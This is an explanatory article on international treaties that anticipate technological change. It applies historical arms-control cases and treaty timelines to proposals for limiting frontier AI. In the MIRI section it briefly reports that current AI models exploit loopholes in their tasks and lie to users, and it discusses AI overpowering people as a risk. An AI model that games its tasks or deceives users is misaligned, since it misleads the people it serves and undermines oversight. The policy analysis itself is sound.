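# International AI Treaties That Anticipate Technological Change

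## What an anticipatory treaty is and why timing matters

An anticipatory treaty is an international agreement that restricts a technology before it exists or before anyone deploys it, or that contains rules for following its later development. Such agreements are uncommon. Arms control mostly concerns weapons that at least one side already has, as Canfil observed in *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019), which draws on data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

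Artificial intelligence (AI) has given the exception practical importance, because the systems that worry many researchers most have not been built yet, and the systems companies sell change within months. In April 2026, more than 100 people from governments, AI companies, universities and national laboratories met in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the aim of anticipatory arms control as restraint before a technology takes military form or becomes hard to restrict.

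### Treaty terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, even if it is called a convention, pact or charter. A party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Ratification is the formal act of consent, usually after a vote or legal review at home. Entry into force is the date on which the obligations begin, and it normally depends on a minimum number of ratifications. A protocol is a treaty that adds to an earlier one, and states usually have to ratify it separately. An annex is an attachment that forms part of the treaty and holds technical detail, such as a list of chemicals. It is often easier to amend than the main text.

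The difference between signing and ratifying a treaty matters a good deal for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. Two years later, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union had deposited on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force about three months after that, according to the Council of Europe.

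Signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio explained in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). They have not yet taken on all the duties in the text.

### Two senses of anticipation

An early restriction is a limit that states accept before any of them has the technology. For example, states agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 not to build military bases on the Moon, two and a half years before anyone stood on it.

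Built-in adaptation means that a treaty includes procedures for changing its rules as the technology changes. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without having to ratify a new agreement.

A treaty can have one of these features without the other. The ban on Moon bases had no procedure for revising it as rockets improved. The Montreal Protocol had many such procedures, but the chemicals it first covered had been on the market for decades. Proposals for AI also lean one way or the other. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a pure example of early restriction because its parties would prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.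 *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* leans towards adaptation. It proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a certain scale, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks they found unacceptable. The structure around those duties would be flexible so that it could be changed in response to new research.

A reactive treaty deals with a technology already in use. The usual example is the ban on anti-personnel land mines. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that it requires states to be open about eliminating their stockpiles. Such a requirement makes sense only for weapons that have already been built.

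Non-binding principles differ from treaties in legal force. Much AI diplomacy so far has been non-binding, including the safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and the seven principles from the Pacific Grove meeting, one of which would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement among exporters, the Missile Technology Control Regime, has had some success in limiting the spread of missiles. In their account, states hold back mainly because they fear that a rival will respond in kind. A formal text helps mainly by making clear what everyone has promised, which is a modest benefit for a simple ban and probably a larger one for rules that have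 to change on a schedule.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries, armies and people's habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

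At the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, governments tried to write rules for weapons that were still developing, and they guessed wrong in more than one way. They prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities from the air because they assumed defended ones could protect themselves. Air defences then turned out to be weak, so the rule gave too little protection. The governments also banned expanding bullets, which Lamberth and Scharre say proved less of a problem than the drafters had feared. Police forces now use these bullets widely because they are less likely to pass through a target and hit a bystander.

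The same two analysts also argue that a ban on a weapon may be easier to get before armed forces add it to their arsenals and rely on it for defence. Shaw and colleagues expect the same of AI, and think there is considerably less room for restraint once companies have released a capability or nuclear planners have adopted it. They present this as a forecast, but it follows the pattern of earlier weapons.

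Canfil argues that ignorance about effects, the problem Collingridge describes, is not the whole explanation, because states mostly do not seek early limits even when they can foresee a danger. He attributes this to secrecy. A state with a lead hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and rivals hide theirs, so the leading state cannot tell how close behind they are. By the time it finds out, the technology has usually emerged or is already in service. If Canfil is right, the early period, when limits are easier to set, can pass without any government noticing that a deal would have been in its interest.

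The two senses of anticipation, early restriction and built-in adaptation, are two ways of coping with the dilemma. States that restrict early act while change is still easy and accept that they may have guessed wrong. With built-in adaptation, they try to limit the harm from a wrong guess by keeping the rule easy to revise. Collingridge's own advice was closer to built-in adaptation, since he favoured decisions that people could easily correct later.

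### How fast the subject of the treaty moves

Four terms are needed to put numbers on this.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Third Way, an American think tank, says today's frontier models can reason through complex problems, write software and run agents that use digital tools on their own. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 is now far behind the frontier, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

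Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 of these operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as researchers find better methods. If it doubles, a developer can get the same result from half the compute, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective. Progress can also speed up without compute growing any faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that faster growth in compute was not the reason. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its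 own research, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

The last term is the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can handle. METR's staff estimate how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. They then run the AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes, because the horizon measures difficulty and not the system's speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete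 Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace may have picked up since 2024.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a negotiation lasting *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) over an 18-month negotiation and 4,096-fold (2^12) over four years. The table gives the same calculation for a doubling time of seven months and shows in brackets what a 16-hour horizon at the start of talks would grow to, counting 40 hours to a working week and 2,000 to a working year.

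| Doubling time | After 18 months | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 23-fold (9 working weeks) | about 4,100-fold (33 working years) |
| 7 months | about 6-fold (2.4 working weeks) | about 116-fold (11 working months) |

This is extrapolation, and the right-hand column involves a great deal of it. There are also reasons to doubt the underlying measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning, in the version online in September 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. The reason is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) noted the difficulty in the title of their update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly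 and are getting harder to measure*.

The measured horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. A METR (2026) note on the limits of the measure reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on making coffee in the real world. A 23-fold longer horizon also does not mean 23 times the danger, or a 23-fold increase in anything else a treaty might address.

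The writer Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared such projections with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI, and found that real work is messier and the tasks AI can complete are much shorter. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short series, but it measures actual work, and if the result holds up, even the seven-month row may overstate growth. The argument about timing still holds if growth is somewhat slower, because a sixfold or even threefold change during the talks is enough to make a technical definition settled in the first month outdated.

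### How long treaties take

The Outer Space Treaty shows how quickly states can bring a treaty into force. The United States and the Soviet Union both put forward drafts in June 1966, and the treaty entered into force about 16 months later, on 10 October 1967. Negotiators had a head start because the United Nations General Assembly had adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963. The treaty also depended mainly on agreement between two governments, a condition that Lamberth and Scharre think made Cold War arms control easier in general.

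The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 17 years to negotiate and bring into force. A working group in Geneva took up the subject in 1980, the convention opened for signature in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea took nearly 21 years, from the first session of its negotiating conference in December 1973 to its entry into force in November 1994. Part of that delay was over the rules for mining the deep seabed. Most industrialised countries disliked these rules and stayed out until a further agreement rewrote them in 1994, when commercial mining had still not begun.

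Three treaties are too few to establish an average, but their timelines differ enough to affect what drafters can write. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 16-fold over a period as long as the Outer Space talks, and a well-drafted text might just accommodate that. Over 17 years, the same formula gives 51 doublings, or growth by a factor in the quadrillions, which is not a meaningful forecast. At any plausible rate of progress, no drafter could write a fixed technical rule that would last that long.

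The Council of Europe's convention, the one AI treaty with a track record, falls in between. It took roughly two years to negotiate, according to GPPi, a think tank in Berlin. By the autumn of 2026, after another two years of ratification, it had not entered into force.

Even in force, the treaty would not limit the pace of AI development. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026), and it does not cap how capable a system may be or how much compute a developer may use. The understanding that the American and Chinese presidents reached in November 2026 concerns human involvement in military decisions. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the end of that month, no binding treaty limited the development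 of frontier AI.

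## When states have restricted weapons before having them

States have occasionally agreed to limit weapons that none of them had deployed. If Canfil is right that secrecy usually hides when such a deal would be worthwhile, these exceptions need explaining. He argues that early control appeals to an unusually far-sighted state that has reason to think its lead will be short.

### Why a leader would give up its lead

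A state that is first to work on a new weapon can build it and hold an advantage until rivals catch up, or it can propose a ban to them while nobody has it. The longer the state expects to be the only one with the weapon, the less attractive a ban is. A toy calculation, much cruder than the learning model in Canfil's paper, illustrates this.

Suppose the weapon will matter for *T* years. The leader gains *b* in every year that it alone has the weapon and loses *c* in every year after a rival catches up, while a ban is worth zero to everyone. If the lead lasts *L* years, building the weapon beats the ban when *bL* is greater than *c*(*T* − *L*), which is the same as

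*L* > *cT* / (*b* + *c*).

With *T* = 15, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the break-even lead is five years. A government that believes it is eight years ahead will build the weapon, and one that believes it is three years ahead will want the ban. Secrecy can leave a state that is really three years ahead believing it is eight years ahead until the weapon is nearly finished, and by then it is in a competition it cannot win.

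The rival must also agree to a ban. In an earlier version of the theory, presented at a Harvard seminar, Canfil noted that an adversary who learns to exploit a technology may no longer want to negotiate about it. That version also gave more weight to politics inside governments. Leaders know little about a distant technology, so they rely on advisers, whose organisations give them reasons to push for more or less research. A leader who is pessimistic about the future may then choose a ban as a hedge. In the seminar abstract, Canfil called anticipatory bans far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested, but he now stresses that states seldom restrict a promising weapon before it works. Both statements can be true if most technologies that states ban early are not very promising.

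Canfil supports the current theory with case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, as well as his data on anticipatory agreements. The case studies matter more here because a list of agreements can show how often states acted early but not what they gave up by doing so. His other data set, on the wording of arms control agreements since 1850, appears in the Stanton Foundation's *Nuclear Weapons Policies and Strategies* (2023). It records the number of words and distinct provisions in each agreement, both of which have risen over time. Canfil suspects that the extra detail makes treaties become outdated faster, since a very specific rule is hard to apply to a weapon its drafters never imagined.

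Five agreements allow a rough test of the theory. This set excludes the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, because it came after Hiroshima, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because it mainly limited systems that both sides were already building.

| Agreement | What existed at signature | What it banned | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Balloons, few of them steerable; no aeroplanes | Dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods, for five years | Building such weapons; using them in a war that a non-party had joined |
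| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Long-range missiles and military satellites; no nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space; bases and weapons tests on the Moon | Missiles that pass through space; military satellites; conventional weapons in orbit |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Submarines with nuclear missiles; no launchers on the ocean floor | Weapons of mass destruction, and launchers or stores for them, on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles out | Submarines; a coastal state's own 12-mile zone |
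| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Cloud seeding, already used in war; research on hurricanes | Hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another party | Research; peaceful uses; smaller effects |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes, and two models on sale | Using or transferring laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | Building and owning them; temporary dazzling; accidental blinding |

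### Weather weapons

The convention on environmental modification has the best documentation of the five, and its history follows the theory closely.

In Operation Popeye, the US Air Force seeded clouds over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia from 1967 to 1972, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and slow the movement of troops and supplies on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Newspapers began to expose the operation in 1971, while the government was still denying it. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* describes the top-secret briefing in 1974 at which two senators learned its true extent. Canfil (2024), in *Can they control the weather?*, argues that the United States gave up weather weapons because it feared they would fall into the wrong hands, which would mean the treaty was not simply a way out of the scandal.

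Canfil draws on hundreds of pages of declassified documents. In 1971 officials in the Nixon administration thought rainmaking was ready or nearly so, and they expected to be able to use hurricanes in war by the end of the decade. Despite criticism of Popeye, the White House at first wanted a tenfold increase in funding for a successor, Project Compatriot. But by late 1972 American intelligence believed that the Soviets were probably ahead. The CIA estimated that the Soviet programme was six times the size of the American one and trailed it only in hurricane modification, by five to seven years. Washington could spend far more on a technology it barely understood, with no assurance of winning, or it could try to get the whole field banned for both sides. Canfil finds that by 1974 it preferred a ban.

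American negotiators also tried to protect rainmaking and fog control, which their country already did well. *Negotiating a treaty on environmental modification warfare* (Juda, 1978) notes that an American arms control official told senators in January 1976 that the "long-lasting" threshold might mean about a week. The understanding that negotiators finally attached to the text defined it as several months, or roughly a season, and "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres. An operation can do a good deal of harm without meeting any of the three thresholds.

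The convention only partly restricted weapons before states had them. Rainmaking already existed, and the United States wanted to keep it outside the ban. But both superpowers agreed to give up the concepts that nobody could yet make work, such as artificial earthquakes and hurricanes steered at an enemy.

It is harder to say whether the treaty then held anyone back. Canfil suggests that the convention is arguably why weather control is still primitive. This is difficult to accept for hurricanes, because the treaty allowed peaceful research and Project STORMFURY, the American programme to weaken hurricanes by seeding them, continued until 1983. It ended after scientists found that hurricanes contained too little supercooled water for seeding to work, and that they could not distinguish the supposed effects of seeding from natural changes in the storms. The American decision to negotiate looks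 like real restraint, since officials wanted the weapon and thought it feasible. Compliance in the decades since may have more to do with the physical difficulty of controlling the weather than with the treaty.

### Bombs from balloons

The Hague declaration of 1899 banned dropping projectiles from balloons. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* places it among several attempts by that conference to restrict novel weapons, including gas projectiles. Balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much military use, but delegates limited the ban to five years because they expected better airships soon. The first Zeppelin flew in July 1900 and the Wright brothers' aeroplane in December 1903, both before the ban expired.

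Governments met again in 1907 but failed to agree on a renewal that all the main powers would ratify. France, Germany and Italy had ratified the 1899 ban but opposed extending it. Arthur Kuhn, an American lawyer writing in 1910, attributed their opposition to the progress each had made in aeronautics. He thought states had accepted the original ban because they had so little progress to give up. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in November 1911, and by the end of the First World War every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.

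Britain moved the other way. It had refused to ratify in 1899, when a senior British soldier was urging the army to look into dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 it supported a longer ban, because aircraft now seemed likely to undermine the Royal Navy. This is close to what Canfil's theory would predict, although the lead Britain feared losing was in an older technology. A weapon's usefulness therefore does not always count against a ban, since states may want to prohibit a weapon because they expect it to be very useful to someone else.

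The lapsed declaration still influenced later efforts to regulate air warfare. In 1923, lawyers drew up fuller rules, which governments never adopted. The League of Nations nevertheless cited those rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a court in Tokyo treated them as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not agree on detailed rules for attacks from the air until 1977. A ban on explosive bullets in 1868 likewise gave delegates in 1899 a precedent for banning expanding ones. Britain resisted the 1899 ban but had accepted it by 1907.

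On this evidence, an early ban should be judged both by what it prevented and by what later negotiators were able to build on it. The declaration on balloons failed at prevention but served fairly well as a foundation. But building on it took 78 years, spanning two world wars, which makes it a poor model for a technology that changes within months.

### Outer space and the seabed

It is harder to show that anyone wanted the weapons banned in 1967 and 1971.

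A nuclear weapon in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and its owner can't easily repair it. Missiles on land and in submarines did the same job better, and the United States had said publicly in 1962 that it had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. States also had a positive reason to keep nuclear weapons out of space, because an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres up had damaged several satellites in July 1962.

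The one orbital weapon for which there was clear demand stayed outside the Outer Space Treaty's ban. The Soviet Union wanted to be able to attack from a direction that American radars were not watching, so it developed a missile that put a warhead into a low orbit and brought it down before it had completed a full circuit. Soviet engineers were testing the system when the treaty entered into force in October 1967. A few weeks later, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, described it in public and said it did not break the treaty, partly because the warhead would never complete an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed the system and kept it in service until the early 1980s.

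The alternative to seabed weapons was even better. American submarines had carried nuclear missiles on patrol since 1960, and unlike a launcher fixed to the ocean floor, a submarine can move away from an enemy searching for it. Even so, the American military did not welcome the treaty. Juda recounts that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in 1968 against ruling out seabed weapons because they might later offer some advantage.

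Wheeler's objection is weak evidence that the military saw the ban as a loss. He was asking to keep an option open, which required no spending, whereas the Nixon White House had wanted ten times the funding for its weather programme. Canfil pairs weather weapons with deep-sea launch systems. The deep-sea case is useful for his theory because the system never reached service, but it is less useful as evidence that states will give up something they badly want.

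### Blinding lasers

Blinding laser weapons were almost ready. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban in 1986, with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They made no progress at first because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC during the campaign, described general indifference among states that saw no urgent problem.

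Indifference also makes early bans harder to get, because a government that doesn't care about a weapon has no reason to build it but also no reason to send diplomats to negotiate about it. Campaigners against a future weapon have no victims to point to, so they need a comparison. In a 1994 pamphlet, the ICRC compared lasers to gas, which had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995, two laser weapons capable of blinding people came on the market, which made it difficult to dismiss the problem as imaginary.

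The US Department of Defense had its own programme and had opposed a ban. Under pressure from Human Rights Watch and others, it changed its position, and it cancelled the programme shortly before the conference that adopted the protocol in October 1995. The reversal is consistent with Canfil's theory, because American planners could not count on a long lead once such weapons were for sale. A simpler explanation is that armed forces did not expect the weapon to be of much use. The protocol still allowed them to use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and damage enemy optics, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. It also allowed lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which American troops later used at checkpoints in Iraq.

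### Restraint or indifference

These cases share a selection problem because states tend to ban weapons they can do without. CNAS (2022), a think tank in Washington, summarises a model by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof in which eight factors influence whether a ban succeeds. One is that countries resist giving up a weapon of proven value. Morton Royse made much the same point in a 1928 book on aerial bombardment. If they are right, states may have a long record of complying with early bans simply because they did not want the weapons.

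Suppose a state would have built a weapon with probability *p* without a ban, and builds it with probability *q* under the ban. The ban's effect is *p* − *q*. Decades of compliance show that *q* is low, but they are not evidence about *p*. If *p* was only 10%, even perfect compliance cut the chance of the weapon by just ten percentage points.

The best place to look for evidence about *p* is the period before a treaty is signed, in budget requests, field trials and objections from the armed forces. By this standard, weather weapons score highest, because they had been used in war and more funding had been requested for them, and orbital bombs score lowest.

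The order of events also helps show whether a treaty caused restraint. The case for restraint is much stronger if a government ended a working programme because it had decided to accept a ban than if the programme had already failed when talks began, in which case the treaty deserves little credit. The timing of the American laser programme's end roughly fits the first case, but it can't show whether the treaty caused the cancellation or a loss of military interest made the treaty acceptable. Internal documents from 1995 on the reasons for the decision would be better evidence of the cause than another 30 years of compliance.

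Two comparisons would make it clearer whether a treaty is the reason states go without a weapon. One is with states that could build the weapon but never joined the treaty. If they also go without it, the treaty is probably not the reason. The other is with activity that the treaty only just permits. Juda reports that in the debate on environmental modification, Mexico's representative complained that partial bans encourage research on whatever remains legal, and pointed out that the number of nuclear tests rose sharply after the partial test ban of 1963. A surge in activity that is only just legal shows that states want capabilities close to the banned ones, but it may also mean that they wrote the ban to permit everything they planned to do.

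A weapons ban is tested most when states come to want the weapon. The balloon declaration failed that test within eight years. The Outer Space Treaty may be facing it now. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied, and in April of that year Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Solar geoengineering, meaning attempts to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, could test the convention on environmental modification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon* (2024) attributes the fear that geoengineering will be turned into a weapon partly to the cloud seeding in Vietnam. If states develop the technology and still don't use it against each other, that will be better evidence for the convention than any so far.

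### The case for acting early on AI

Shaw and colleagues argue for anticipatory arms control on AI partly because the alternatives are weak. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had already removed every mention of AI from the draft. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective means of verification. If AI changes nuclear or biological risks quickly, these bodies are unlikely to respond in time.

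Shaw and colleagues also think AI is a poor fit for the older kind of treaty, which limited things inspectors could count. Much of AI's effect would come through other systems. For example, an AI tool that helps interpret warnings could change how a government reads a rival's behaviour in a crisis, or lead it to believe it has a brief advantage it must use. AI might also help a technically advanced state get past a bottleneck in a weapons programme. The researchers consider these risks more neglected than human extinction or a terrorist with a homemade bomb, which dominate public debate.

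They propose a standing forum, which would fall some way short of a treaty, where AI developers, governments and weapons experts would work out shared standards. They argue that each group sees only part of the problem. Their models are the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, and the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought scientists together to discuss nuclear dangers. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed the idea, and a second meeting is due in April 2027.

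A forum like this could help with the problem Canfil describes if developers told governments enough about their progress for each side to judge its lead more accurately. The forum alone would not make anyone willing to give up a lead. AI differs from most of the weapons in the table because demand for it is enormous and its civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart. Shaw and colleagues accept that the difficulty of telling them apart makes formal limits harder.

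The historical cases therefore support narrow limits more than broad ones. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reach a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, arguing that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that agreement may be possible in specific cases. Few leaders want a machine to decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons, so a rule against it, which the Pacific Grove principles include, resembles the bans on orbital and seabed weapons. A limit on how capable frontier AI may become would require states to give up something they want very much. Of the five cases, weather weapons come closest to that, and the United States preferred a ban on them only after its intelligence agencies had concluded that it was probably behind.

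## The argument for agreeing early and the objections to it

People who want governments to limit advanced AI before anyone builds it rely on an argument with four premises, although few of them set out all four in one place:

1. People can foresee some harms of advanced AI well enough to write rules about them.
2. Governments that wait for proof may get it only after the harm is irreversible, or after powerful interests have formed around the technology.
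3. States agree more easily while none of them knows who will gain.
4. A mistaken early rule costs less than a late one.

A government could accept the first two and still refuse to sign a treaty, because they describe a danger and a deadline but don't address what the government would give up by signing or whether its rivals would join.

### Foreseeing the harm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, makes the most far-reaching case for agreeing early. Its argument, set out by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from how AI systems are made. Developers train a system instead of programming its behaviour line by line. Training sets billions or trillions of numerical values, and nobody can tell from them how the system will act in an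 unfamiliar situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to stop this. The MIRI researchers expect much harder problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

They offer this as reason for worry and do not claim to have proved it. They think a 10% chance of human extinction is enough to justify a halt, since governments strictly regulate industries such as nuclear power over risks hundreds of times less likely.

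The legal scholars Michal Saliternik and Sivan Shlomo Agon, who contributed to *Time, Technology, and International Law*, argue more generally that governments often neglect problems they can see coming. The negotiators of the World Trade Organization's rules expected electronic commerce to become common but still wrote rules poorly suited to it. When states revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, they had ordinary outbreaks in mind and left out genetically engineered pathogens. *Proactive International Law* (2024), by the same two scholars, describes the same neglect in the law on terrorism, refugees and arms control. These examples suggest that lack of foresight is only part of the problem.

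For AI, though, forecasts differ widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at everything. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2047. When they were asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the answer was 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 for the first question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months without reaching agreement.

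All of those figures predate today's AI systems, and some respondents would surely answer differently now. They still show that a treaty should depend little on any one forecast.

Some rules hardly depend on forecasts. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons works equally well whether superintelligence arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. By contrast, a limit on training compute needs an estimate of how much compute is dangerous. The MIRI researchers say nobody has one, so they propose a low limit. People can foresee a harm clearly without knowing what a rule against it should measure. An agreement to share the profits of AI would also need forecasts, of how large the profits will be and who will receive them.

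### Waiting for proof

A note to the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website advises against taking smaller steps first because the situation may not "get much clearer before it's too late." If the first clear evidence that an AI system can overpower people comes when one does, no government will be able to act on it.

A second version of the argument concerns verification and does not depend on any view about superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Persuasion in June 2026 that advanced AI still needs a large and visible industry. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. The data centres are visible in satellite images. Miotti expects that as chips and algorithms improve, the necessary resources will shrink, possibly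 within a few years, until nobody can monitor them. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that delay will make a robust inspection system harder to build, as hardware spreads and the supply chain becomes less concentrated.

The premise also applies to interests that become entrenched. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch" between those with the power to govern AI and those with an interest in doing so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the point to domestic politics. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to use AI to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who could take control, those people will have a reason to resist such a rule and more power to do so.

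*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking, and treats hasty law as a threat itself. This objection is useful because people can say "we cannot wait for proof" about any technology. That argument is worth acting on only if there is some evidence that proof would come too late.

There is better evidence about verification than about superintelligence, because anyone can check how many companies make advanced chips and whether that number is rising, but nobody can check in advance whether a dangerous system would give useful warning signs. This favours the smaller steps that the draft treaty's note advises against. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the major powers began tracking the location of all AI chips straight away, a secret data centre would become much less likely. It also suggests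 a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. These measures would not stop anyone from training a model, but they would keep a stricter treaty possible.

### Not knowing who will gain

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a bargain between the United States and China to show how not knowing who will win can help countries agree. Each promises that if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, because most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They would have to agree early, because once one side has won, it has no reason to share.

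Suppose a government values a share *s* of future resources at √*s*, so that the first part of the share matters most to it. If it expects to win everything in a race with probability *p* and otherwise get nothing, the race is worth *p* to it. A share guaranteed by an early agreement is better whenever √*s* > *p*, or *s* > *p*². Two governments that each expect to win with 60% probability would each accept anything over 36%, so many divisions would satisfy both. If each is 75% confident, each wants more than 56%, and no division can satisfy both. Agreement is therefore possible despite some overconfidence, but only if governments are averse to risk. A government that cared only about its expected share would refuse any deal that gave it less than *p*, so even slight overconfidence on both sides would make agreement impossible.

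Economists have found a similar effect in models of environmental treaties. In 1998 Na and Shin modelled three countries that pay the same to cut pollution but benefit from the cuts by different amounts. All three have the same reason to join a treaty if they negotiate before they know which of them will benefit most, but if they find out first, a country that expects little benefit may stay out. In *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2012) noted that later papers had confirmed this result. They found it puzzling that learning more should do harm when the world was spending so much on climate research, and set out to test the result with more countries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which models AI companies, also supports agreeing early. It finds that when no company is clearly ahead, a promise to share very large profits can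 often improve safety without lowering any company's expected payoff.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that uncertainty can instead keep states out of a treaty if they expect later events to change what they get from it. In a random sample of agreements, she found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to give a treaty an end date. So not knowing who will gain can lead states to join a treaty, but it also makes them want a way out. The bargain to share power after superintelligence would lose most of its value if the winner could leave.

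It's also unclear how ignorant the two leading governments are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and warns that the incentive to sign may depend heavily on this gap. By Canfil's reasoning, a seven-month lead should make the United States want a ban, because a rival will soon catch up. That holds only if catching up is possible. If American leaders come to believe that the first superintelligence will settle the contest for good, they could see even a short lead as decisive and would no longer think they were bargaining under ignorance.

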